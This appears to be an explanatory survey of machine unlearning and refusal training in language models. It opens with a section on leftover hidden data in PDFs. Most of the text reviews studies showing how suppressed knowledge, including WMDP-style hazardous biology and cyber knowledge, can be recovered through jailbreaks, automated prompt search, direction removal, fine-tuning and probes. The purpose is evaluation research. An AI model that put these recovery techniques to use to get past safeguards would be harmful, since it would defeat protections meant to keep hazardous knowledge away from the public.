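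The name of a program is much less sensitive than a covered sentence, so the 65% doesn't measure how often secrets were exposed. But the name can still help an attacker find people who use old software with known weaknesses. By comparing files over time, Adhatarao and Lauradoux identified 154 employees at 19 agencies who hadn't changed or updated their PDF software for at least two years. The NSA publishes advice on sanitization, but none of the 82 files the researchers collected from its website were at level 3.

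Adhatarao and Lauradoux recommend Adobe Acrobat as the only reliable way to reach level 3. *Paper notes*, a blog post about their study, argues that this overlooks metadata inside embedded pictures, fonts and other objects. The post describes mat2, a tool that instead turns every page into a picture and builds a new PDF from the pictures.

### The places an inspector has to check

The 2008 NSA guide lists eleven main kinds of hidden data in PDF files:

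| Kind | What may remain in the file |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Author, title, software and dates |
| Embedded content and attachments | Whole files, or audio behind an invisible icon |
| Scripts | Details of computer systems or business processes |
| Hidden layers | Parts of a drawing with their display switched off |
| Embedded search index | Words from earlier versions of the document |
| Stored form data | Answers that people typed into a form |
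| Review comments | Notes between the people who edited the document |
| Hidden page, image and update data | Earlier versions of a page |
| Obscured text and images | Text behind a picture, or white text on white |
| Undisplayed code comments | Notes in the file's code that no viewer shows |
| Unreferenced data | Objects missing from the file's index |

A word deleted from every page may remain in the file's search index or bookmarks. Bland and colleagues mention a contract between the European Union and the drug company AstraZeneca whose bookmarks contained redacted funding information.

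The NSA's procedure removes most of these by having Acrobat rebuild the file without them, but it can't remove all of them automatically. For instance, Acrobat's cleaning tool keeps images that lie behind other images, because the one on top may be partly transparent and the page may need both. The guide therefore recommends that a person also check the document before converting it.

This is laborious, but an inspector can finish it because the number of objects is finite. Letter positions aren't on the NSA's list, and they aren't really hidden data, because the viewing program needs them to draw the visible page. How much a reader can infer from them also depends on what the reader already knows. Hundreds of American surnames may fit a gap, but if the reader knows that the missing name belongs to a member of Congress, only one of the 535 may fit. An inspector can't tell from the file how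 short a reader's list of candidates is.

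## Refusal training and the model taught to forget Harry Potter

The simplest way to hide what a language model knows is to instruct it to act ignorant, which leaves its weights unchanged. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) gives examples from a chat model instructed this way about the Harry Potter books. When a prompt described a time-travel device belonging to Hermione, the model replied that it had "never heard of such a thing, Hermione". In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a similar instruction. GPT-4 answered that it couldn't discuss "He Who Shall Not Be Named" as a character in the Harry Potter series, which confirmed the connection it was supposed to hide.

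Refusal training builds this behaviour into the weights. The developer pairs each question about the unwanted subject with a reply such as "I can't help with that", then fine-tunes the model on the pairs. The loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the refusal, so once that reaches 0.99, training has almost nothing left to correct. A model that has lost the fact can get the same loss as one that still holds it but refuses, so training does not favour removing the fact. The model's knowledge of the subject also helps it recognise which questions to refuse.

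Training a model to say "I don't know" works the same way, with a different reply. It can mislead a reader more, because a model that had never learned the fact could honestly give the same reply. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) treats training a model to give a rejection as one of three families of unlearning methods, and argues that multiple-choice tests can't fully measure it. A test that records only which of A, B, C or D a model prefers may never show the refusal.

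### A thin wrapper over abilities that survive

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied whether fine-tuning removes abilities or only hides them. They trained very small models on artificial tasks, so they knew exactly what each model had learned.

One task was counting letters in a string. In one version, 999 of every 1,000 counting examples in pretraining involved counting a's, and the remaining one involved counting b's. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count only b's, using strings that each had one more b than a's. The model could therefore get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. After this fine-tuning, its accuracy at reporting the number of a's collapsed. Someone who saw only the outputs might have concluded that the old ability was gone.

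Jain and colleagues then switched off some of the model's neurons, the small units that make it up, choosing those whose removal would most help the old task. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, which means small changes to the weights at each step, switching off 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the counting of a's, though the new skill got worse. They could also recover the number of a's from the model's internal activity with a simple classifier. They called the small change that fine-tuning added a "wrapper".

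They also measured how fast the old ability returned when they trained the models on it again. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in the other direction, models that had seen plenty of b's in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had rarely seen b's took about 3,000. A comparison model, pretrained to count b's and then taught to count a's, took 4,500 and needed a higher learning rate. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is not large, so in this version inspecting the neurons gives better evidence than measuring the speed. Fine-tuning also wasn't always superficial, since at the higher learning rate the classifier recovered the old count less well in models that had rarely seen b's.

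A second experiment used models that write short children's stories in English. Jain and colleagues pretrained them to include features such as a plot twist on request, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. They compared the results with a control that had never seen a story with a twist in pretraining. One of the fine-tuned models started level with the control, with twists in 12% of its stories:

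| Training steps | Fine-tuned to stop writing twists | Never trained on twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The early lead suggests that the ability to write twists had survived. But nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of 1/16, so each may be based on as few as 16 stories.

These are old results from tiny models. The 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* similarly reports that both unlearning and safety fine-tuning mainly obscure knowledge in full-sized language models.

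### How two researchers unlearned Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make a model continue any sentence as if it had never been trained on the books, a more ambitious goal than making it refuse. They used Llama-2-7b, a chat model that Meta had pretrained using 184,000 hours of processor time. Their fine-tuning took about one hour.

Eldan and Russinovich first considered gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the true text. But if the text is "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is Harry'", lowering the probability of the last word would mostly damage the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is". And if the text says that Harry's two best friends are Ron and Hermione, lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most likely next word. The model needs a harmless alternative to learn instead, which they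 called the generic prediction. They combined two ways of finding it.

The first starts by making the problem worse. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, along with synthetic articles and discussions about them, to get a "reinforced" model. This copy brings up Harry Potter at the slightest excuse. For example, it completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even if nothing else in the prompt mentions the books. Words that become more likely in the reinforced model are probably specific to Harry Potter, so the method marks them down:

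generic score = baseline score − α × max(0, reinforced score − baseline score)

The baseline is the original model. The scores, called logits, are the numbers that a model converts into probabilities, and α was 5.

After "Harry Potter studies", one of the researchers' examples, the original model gave "magic" a probability of 22%, "at" 17% and "the" 9%, which roughly fits scores of 10.0, 9.7 and 9.0. If the reinforced model raises "magic" to 10.4, leaves "at" unchanged and lowers "the" to 8.9, the generic score for "magic" is 10.0 − 5 × 0.4 = 8.0. The other two keep their baseline scores because the formula ignores decreases. "At" then has the highest score, and the sentence might continue "at the local elementary school".

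This fails when the original model already gives a Harry Potter word almost all of the probability, since further training can hardly raise its score. The second way is to change the text. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive terms from the books and an ordinary substitute for each, such as "Jon" for "Harry", "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They put the substitutes into the books and recorded what the original model predicted at each point. When an ordinary name comes before "studies", the model is unlikely to predict "magic" as the next word. In the combined method, these predictions replace the baseline scores in the formula, while the reinforced scores still come from the original text.

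A model trained on the substitutes could learn to change a character's name mid-sentence, as in "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'". To prevent this, the researchers left repeated names out of the loss and made the substitutes less likely after the original name had appeared.

Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the unaltered books, with the highest-scoring generic word as the correct answer at each position. The probabilities after "Harry Potter studies" changed as follows:

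| Next word | Before | After 60 steps | After 100 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 22.4% | 17.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| at | 16.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| the | 8.6% | 20.3% | 44.2% | 57.4% |

When asked who Harry Potter was, the finished model described a British actor, writer and director. Eldan and Russinovich also gave it 300 prompts based on passages from the books and had GPT-4 grade the completions. A completion scored 1 if it revealed something unique to Harry Potter and 0.2 if it only introduced typical themes such as wizards. The average score, which they called familiarity, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. General ability dropped only slightly. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from 0.577 to 0.557.

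Eldan and Russinovich wrote that they had effectively erased the model's ability "to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". They also reported leaks, such as when a request for famous fictional schools produced "Hogwarts School for Magic", from an invented series called "Harry Hex". They thought the leaks revealed nothing beyond what Wikipedia would contain. But they warned that cleverer methods might find more, and published the model so that others could try.

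Shostack asked the model taught to forget Harry Potter ten questions, using an ordinary chat program on a home computer. Two of the answers named Harry Potter. One said a "muggle" is a non-magical person in "the Harry Potter book series by Terry Pratchett", which gets the meaning and the books right but the author wrong. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples in Russian in which a model that had seemingly unlearned Harry Potter described him as a character from J.K. Rowling's novels.

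### Eight tests of the same model

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, examined the published model more systematically. With a later version of GPT-4 as the grader, they found that its familiarity was 77% lower than the original's, a smaller drop than the 98% implied by Eldan and Russinovich's figures. They then ran eight kinds of test:

| Test | What the researchers did | What they found |
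|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Measured familiarity in Spanish and Russian | Both models did worse, and the unlearned one stayed behind |
| Jailbreaks | Used prompts that often get around refusals | Familiarity rose modestly |
| Context | Put a summary or the first lines of the first book in the prompt | Familiarity rose |
| Fine-tuning | Trained on about 1% or 10% of the books | With 10%, familiarity came close to the original's |
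| Trivia | Asked questions about the books | The unlearned model did about as well as the original |
| Internal activity | Trained probes to find the right answer | On easy questions, probes worked equally well on both models |
| Simple instruction | Told the original model to act ignorant | Familiarity fell, but less than with unlearning |
| Side effects | Measured familiarity with related subjects | It fell for four of five subjects |

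The last two tests show that the unlearning did more than a one-line instruction could and that it also damaged the model's knowledge of related subjects such as English mythology, but they don't measure whether the targeted knowledge remains. The fine-tuning result is hard to interpret because the training text came from the books.

The trivia results are much clearer. The unlearned model slightly outperformed the original on questions that needed a short written answer, and came close to it on questions with two options. A model scores higher on Familiarity when it produces words like "Hogwarts", which Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model to avoid. A two-option question requires only the letter A or B, so a model can show that it knows the answer without producing any of those words. Their training had changed how the model continued passages of fiction, but questions could still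 elicit much of what it knew about the story.

The cross-language result doesn't contradict the Russian examples either. Lynch and colleagues measured an average over many completions, and an average can stay low even if a few direct questions get correct answers.

### Reading answers from a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. In Llama-2-7b, the list has 4,096 numbers. If h is the list for the last token of a two-option question, a linear probe computes

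p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where p is the estimated probability that the answer is A. The term w·h multiplies each number in h by its own coefficient in w and adds up the results, and b is a constant. The researcher trains only w and b, on questions with known answers, and leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe then does better than guessing on new questions, the model's activity must contain something related to the right answer.

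Lynch and colleagues trained a probe of this kind at every layer of both models. On easy questions, the probes found the right answer about as often in the unlearned model as in the original, and more often than the original model gave it in its own replies. On hard questions, they found it slightly less often in the unlearned model. The researchers also tried probes that learn without labelled answers by looking for a consistent contrast between the two options, but the results varied more from layer to layer.

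The wrong options in the easy questions were less plausible, so the probes might partly have detected plausibility rather than knowledge of the books. Testing an oracle model never trained on the books would have measured this effect, but the study compared the unlearned model only with the original. The small gap on the hard questions is more convincing because their wrong options also came from the world of the books.

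A linear probe can also miss information. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model's internal activity can contain a fact even when its outputs reveal nothing about it. At the last step, the model multiplies its internal numbers by a fixed table to get one score per token, then converts the scores into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give three tokens the same probabilities (about 67%, 24% and 9%) as scores of 7, 6 and 5. If a fact affects the internal numbers only in a way that raises every score equally, it has no effect on the output.

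The proof shows only that this can happen. To find out whether real unlearning causes it, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a more powerful kind of probe, which writes out an answer in words. They trained it on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. In one example, the unlearned model answered a question about a news article with 2004, but the probe produced the correct answer, 2005, from the activity three layers earlier. Across three benchmarks, the probes often recovered more than the models' answers revealed. The researchers also found substantial leakage from RMU, a method that scrambles internal activity and had looked successful when earlier researchers tested it with linear probes.

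A more powerful probe is more likely to have learned to answer some questions by itself. Testing on held-out questions reduces this risk, but training the same kind of probe on an oracle would be a stricter comparison.

### Asking in a different way

Lynch and colleagues tested one unlearned model, and methods have improved since. Studies from 2026 show that results still depend heavily on how the model is prompted. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) had already reported that simple changes to prompts raised accuracy on unlearned material by up to 1,750%. That is a relative increase, so the accuracy must have started below 6%.

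In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested each fact with direct, reverse and indirect questions. For the 1986 Challenger disaster, they asked directly how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. In reverse, they gave the answer, 73 seconds, and asked which shuttle it was. Indirectly, they asked about "the disaster of January 1986" without naming the shuttle. They used 15 variants of each question and counted a fact as forgotten only if none of them revealed it.

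The researchers first applied several unlearning methods using only direct questions. NPO, a more stable method related to gradient ascent, left 16% of the facts recoverable through direct questions and 92% through reverse ones. With RMU, direct questions recovered only 4% of the facts, but direct and indirect questions together recovered 80%.

The reverse questions are weaker evidence than the indirect ones, because a model that remembers only that Challenger broke apart after launch could name the shuttle without knowing about the 73 seconds. The indirect questions require the model to supply the missing fact. When Peleg and colleagues included reverse questions and more varied retained facts in the training, NPO's worst-case figure fell from 96% to 12%, while RMU's stayed at 100%. Some of NPO's leakage therefore came from a narrow training set.

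In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six forms of reasoning with facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. One form chains two facts, for example by asking on which continent a person held citizenship when the model was supposed to forget the country. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent cut accuracy on direct questions by 72% relative to the original model. It cut accuracy by 83% on chained questions but only 33% on questions answerable by elimination. Indirect questions therefore don't always expose more knowledge than direct ones. They can also be easier to guess, since a French-sounding name suggests Europe and an elimination question rules out some of the wrong answers.

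Conversation can bring knowledge back too. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, used the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Unlearning by gradient ascent lowered a Llama model's score on the full test from 67% to 25%, the same as guessing. When the researchers told the model which of its answers were wrong and had it choose again from the other three options, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

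An ordinary conversation beforehand had a smaller effect. In one case, a few multiple-choice questions about sociology raised the biology score from 26% to 33%. Stronger unlearning reduced both kinds of recovery, but the models also stopped changing their answers when told they were wrong. Pan and Wang interpret this as rigidity rather than deeper forgetting. They tested only two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and used only multiple-choice questions.

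Repeating a question is sometimes enough to recover information a model was trained to forget. Reisizadeh and colleagues scored an NPO-trained model at 19 out of 100 for leaking facts about fictional authors when it gave one answer per question, and at 76 when they considered 64 randomly sampled answers. The original model's score also rose, from 27 to 84. Some of the leaked facts could be lucky guesses, since the model had 64 attempts.

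In all these tests, one correct answer that the model could not have guessed or inferred proves that the information remains, but a failure to produce one is only weak evidence of deletion. If 300 randomly chosen prompts reveal nothing, probably fewer than 1% of prompts of that kind would reveal the information, but other kinds might do so more often. *Learning What to Forget* (2026), which scores each fact by its worst result over several rewordings, therefore claims only that none of the attacks tested succeeded.

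*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) shows how easily a failed attempt to recover information can mislead. Two unlearned models scored 25% and 26% on direct biology questions. Under the most successful of several attacks, the first model, which used a method called RMU, reached only 28%, while the second reached 60%. Diamant and colleagues describe the RMU result as robust erasure. But the RMU model also scored only 26% on safe questions about neighbouring biology, all of which the original model had answered correctly, so it may have become unable to answer questions of this type.

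The method that leaked least in Peleg and colleagues' comparison is explicitly a form of refusal training. It teaches the model to reply "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information", even when the reply has already begun with the first words of the true answer. This closes a gap in ordinary refusal training, which mostly affects how a reply begins. After the researchers had unlearned four topics in a small Llama model, their questions revealed 3% of the facts, down from 95%. Adding jailbreaks and questions in French and Spanish didn't raise the figure. This is strong suppression, but the model could produce the same result with every fact still in its weights.

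## Scrambling hazardous knowledge: the WMDP benchmark and RMU

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, and people regularly find jailbreaks that extract it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed unlearning such knowledge before a company offers a model to the public. The model would then have no useful answer even if someone got past its refusals. They also considered filtering hazardous text out of the training data, but warned that attackers could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

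### What WMDP measures

A public list of questions and answers about building weapons could help someone build one, so Li and colleagues based their benchmark on questions about knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as an earlier step in a process or one component of it. The benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 3,668 questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and experts removed any that seemed too sensitive to publish.

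The researchers kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that WMDP is a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous knowledge.

A high score doesn't show that a model could help someone carry out an attack, because the questions don't test whether it can combine facts into a workable plan. Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge, which is a fair inference for an ordinary model but not necessarily for an unlearned one.

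### How RMU works

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, changes a model's internal activity on the forget set. They chose one layer, fairly early in the model, and trained the model to lower this loss:

L = mean over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × mean over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the list of numbers that the chosen layer produces for token t, and h₀(t) is the list that the same layer produces in the original model. The double bars and the small 2 stand for squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The direction u is a random list of numbers, scaled to a length of 1 and fixed throughout training. c sets how far the activity should move in that direction, and α sets how much the retain set counts.

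Suppose each list had only two numbers, u was (0.6, 0.8) and c was 10. The target would be (6, 8). If the layer produced (1, −2) for a forget-set token, the squared distance would be 5² + 10² = 125, and training would push the activity toward the target. If the activity for a retain-set token moved from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the squared distance would be 0.01. Multiplied by α, which was 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, this small change would add 12 to the loss.

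Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a natural stopping point, because the forget term can't fall below zero. It would reach zero if the layer produced the same list, c·u, for every token in the forget set. Later layers would then have no information about the text's content.

Even a partial move in that direction disrupts the later layers. Models of this type rescale the list to a standard size before each layer processes it, so a large random component shrinks everything else. If the useful part had a length of 3 and the random part a length of 300, the useful part would make up only about 1% of what the next layer received. The model then answers questions about the topic with blank lines and disconnected words. An earlier version of the method pushed the activity toward what a novice might produce, but Li and colleagues found that the effect came from the size of the push, so they switched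 to a random direction.

RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, so anything stored in the other 29 is still there after unlearning.

### The scores in 2024

Li and colleagues used RMU to unlearn biology and cybersecurity in three open models. They left out chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. To measure side effects, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of 10. Each cell gives the score before and after unlearning:

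| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

If Zephyr-7B guessed whenever it didn't know an answer, its biology scores mean it knew about 52% of the answers before unlearning and could use about 8% afterwards. Three older unlearning methods left its raw biology score at 44% or higher and damaged its general knowledge much more than RMU did.

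RMU did harm performance on neighbouring subjects. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the same as guessing, and its score on computer security fell from 65% to 45%. The retain set was Wikipedia articles on a wide range of subjects. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked less well when it used these as the retain set, since training on such similar material could reteach the model some of the unwanted knowledge.

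Li and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge. At every layer, linear probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for jailbreak text, using just one question from each subject. It succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 rounds, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the score, and they acknowledged that RMU would not protect a model whose weights were public.

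### Is it different from safety training?

Four months later, in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) estimated the direction of the noise by comparing Zephyr-7B's internal activity before and after RMU. When they stopped the unlearned model from using that direction, it wrote coherent answers again and regained about 71% of its lost WMDP score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. They thought the remaining loss might reflect deeper unlearning.

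*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) refined the same test by estimating a separate direction for each layer. With these directions removed, the RMU model scored 64.7% in biology, compared with 64.4% for the original model, which left no gap that deeper unlearning could explain. Because the researchers had derived the directions from other questions and applied the same ones throughout, the directions could not have supplied the individual answers, so the weights must still have held them.

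Łucki and colleagues wanted to know whether unlearning differs in kind from safety training. They trained one copy of Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on the same topics and used NPO to unlearn them in another. They then ran the same tests on both copies and on the RMU model. The table gives scores on WMDP biology:

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
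| Reading the answer from an intermediate layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Brief fine-tuning on forget-set text | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing directions from the activity | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding text found by automated search | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Switching off selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

RMU was easier to undo than refusal training in four of the five tests. NPO was the hardest to undo, though most of the tests still recovered much of the lost score. NPO also lowered general knowledge more than RMU did, but that alone doesn't explain its resistance, because refusal training lowered general knowledge even more.

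The automated search failed for Li and colleagues but succeeded here because Łucki and colleagues had adapted it to RMU. The noise that disrupts a model's answers also disrupts an ordinary search, so the earlier failure was due more to the search than to the model. With the added text, the restored model could hold a conversation about the questions, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident, so it was not necessarily useful.

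RMU does seem to work differently from refusal. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for a direction that produced refusals in models unlearned with six methods, and found a clean one in only one model, which had been unlearned with a variant of RMU. But Łucki and colleagues' comparison shows that this difference doesn't make the knowledge any harder to recover.

### Rephrased questions and altered weights

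Rewording the questions recovered much less from RMU. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland tried translations, simpler wording and solved examples from other subjects. The 1,750% increase they reported was for a model treated with LLMU, an older method based on gradient ascent. Its accuracy rose from 1% to 17.8%, which is still worse than guessing.

For RMU, the most effective rewording raised the WMDP biology score from 14.6% to 29.3% in Zephyr-7B and from 10.8% to 21.3% in a Llama model. The scores started so low because Doshi and Stickland counted a failure to answer as wrong. Rewording mostly got the models to answer again, and those answers were only slightly better than guesses. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested eight methods and also judged RMU robust, although one kind of prompt brought another method, ELM, back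 to 57.3%.

Doshi and Stickland then fine-tuned their RMU models on ordinary web text. The biology scores rose to 65.7% and 72.0%, almost exactly their levels before unlearning. Tests that used only prompts had missed nearly all of the remaining knowledge.

In 2025, the same difference appeared with newer methods. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-weight Llama model. They ran five tests that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or internal activity. The table shows WMDP biology scores for five of the methods, using whichever test of each type recovered the most:

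| Method | Ordinary questions | Best prompt test | Best test with altered weights or activity | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The other three methods ended at 64% or 65%. A single step of fine-tuning raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR, which its developers designed to withstand fine-tuning, was the only method that largely did, but the resulting model could barely hold a conversation.

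Of the methods that left the model usable, RMU was the hardest to undo in this study, but it was the easiest in Łucki and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different models and tests, so neither ranking is strong evidence. In both, however, every method that left the model usable had only hidden a good deal of the knowledge.

Fine-tuning can also help a developer estimate what future prompts might recover. Che and colleagues tested 65 models, and in 64 of them fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of their five prompt tests. In 60 of the 65, it did at least as well as a private prompt test from the UK AI Security Institute.

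Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put substantial new information into the model. This objection applies to the results from fine-tuning on papers from the forget set. It applies much less to fine-tuning on ordinary web text or to Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts, and not at all to removing a direction from the model's activity.

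### Why the probes found so little

In Łucki and colleagues' tests, RMU hid the answer from inspection better than the other two methods, but it was also the one they could reverse most completely.

This happens because a model processes a question one layer at a time. In the original Zephyr-7B, the right answer became readable around layer 19. RMU adds its noise at layer 7, before the model has worked out the answer, and the later layers then receive too little information about the question to work it out. A probe may therefore find almost nothing at any layer, even though the weights that would produce the answer haven't changed and work as before once the noise is gone.

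Until then, the weights remain intact but unused, like an unreferenced object in a PDF. However, Reisizadeh and colleagues showed with more powerful probes that the scrambling is imperfect.

### When hiding the knowledge may be enough

Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for companies that keep their weights private. Customers can send prompts and perhaps pay to fine-tune a model, but they can't remove directions from its activity or switch off its weights. The company can also apply RMU after a customer's fine-tuning, just before the model is used. One of RMU's developers repeated this defence in reply to Arditi and Chughtai, but admitted being unsure whether RMU should still count as unlearning.

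This is a reasonable defence. The best prompt test in Che and colleagues' study raised RMU's score only to 34%. A company that monitors its service can also notice someone making hundreds of strange requests and close the account. An attacker who needs weeks of work and several accounts may give up or make a mistake. For stopping such attackers, it doesn't matter much whether the weights still contain the knowledge.

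But refusals and filters also make hazardous knowledge harder to get, so RMU is useful only if it adds to their protection. In Łucki and colleagues' study, RMU did slightly worse than refusal training against the most effective text added to prompts. They needed access to the weights to find that text, but anyone could then have used it. RMU may still help as a second barrier, because a prompt that gets past a refusal doesn't necessarily stop RMU's scrambling.

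Unlearning also takes knowledge away from people who need it for defence, especially in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use much the same information. Li and colleagues suggested giving the original model to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, and the unlearned one to everyone else. A company doing this would have to verify who its users were and protect both sets of weights from theft. Doshi and Stickland wrote in 2024 that they knew of no system that used RMU or LLMU in practice.

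### RMU in 2026

Researchers still use RMU as a standard of comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports that a new method, UUE, scores lower than RMU on WMDP biology and cybersecurity while keeping slightly more general knowledge. The tests used Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, two small models from 2023. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) also relies on a WMDP score close to guessing and little loss on MMLU.

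Other methods change the direction or size of the push. Adaptive RMU, described in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), adjusts c based on the size of the model's activity on the forget set. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random direction with one associated with truth. The resulting models unlearned the WMDP topics and did better on a test of truthfulness.

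Low scores on WMDP remain poor evidence of removal. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activity as it runs, without changing its weights. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, below the 28.2% that Li and colleagues reported for RMU, and reduced its MMLU score by less than one point.

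## A test with held-out facts: does the knowledge return when other facts are retaught?

A relearning test can mislead if the fine-tuning examples contain the answers. In 2024 Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then asking about other forgotten facts that nobody could work out from the retraining material.

Facts the models had learned in pretraining came back almost completely. Invented facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning mostly did not, at least with two of the three unlearning methods. The result for invented facts comes from a February 2025 revision, which corrected a data error that had produced the opposite result.

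### What it means for a fact to be gone

Under Deeb and Roger's definition, a fact is gone if the unlearned weights would have been the same had the fact been different. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO), which is 1948. If the year had been 1949 and every text about the WHO had given that date, a model trained on those texts would have slightly different weights. Unlearning removes the fact only if it erases those differences, leaving just the random variation between any two training runs. Someone who received an unlearned model could then only guess whether its training texts had given 1948 or 1949.

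In symbols, the condition is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the model's weights after the original training, U is the unlearning process and Y is the right answer. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about Y. Suppose that someone who studied the unlearned weights could name the right year 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty would be −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the weights would carry about 0.53 bits of information about the answer. The condition requires this figure to be zero.

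The definition works only for facts that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge about the WHO, which a model may keep even after perfect unlearning, is enough to rule out a founding date a million years ago but not to choose between 1948 and 1949.

Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a real language model, because that would require training many copies in both worlds. Deeb and Roger therefore use test scores instead. If a model does well on questions it can't answer by guessing, its weights must contain information about the answers. If it scores close to chance, its weights probably contain little of that information, but the score doesn't prove it.

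### How the test works

The researchers split a set of facts at random into five equal parts and make a model unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four parts, called T, and test it on the remaining part, called V. Retraining on T may also restore the facts in V if unlearning only made the model less likely or unable to produce facts of this kind, but it can't restore them if they are gone.

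Deeb and Roger present this as a contest. An attacker has the unlearned weights and T, and tries to get the highest possible score on V. The developer looks for the unlearning method U* that keeps the attacker's best score lowest:

U* = argmin over U of max over attacks of E[accuracy on V]

The E means an average over different random splits. In the experiments, the attacker always fine-tuned the model on T, which Deeb and Roger call "retraining on T". Each part had 157 questions, so T had 628. They tried six learning rates, checked the score after each of six passes through the data, and kept the best result. They did this for two choices of V and averaged the scores.

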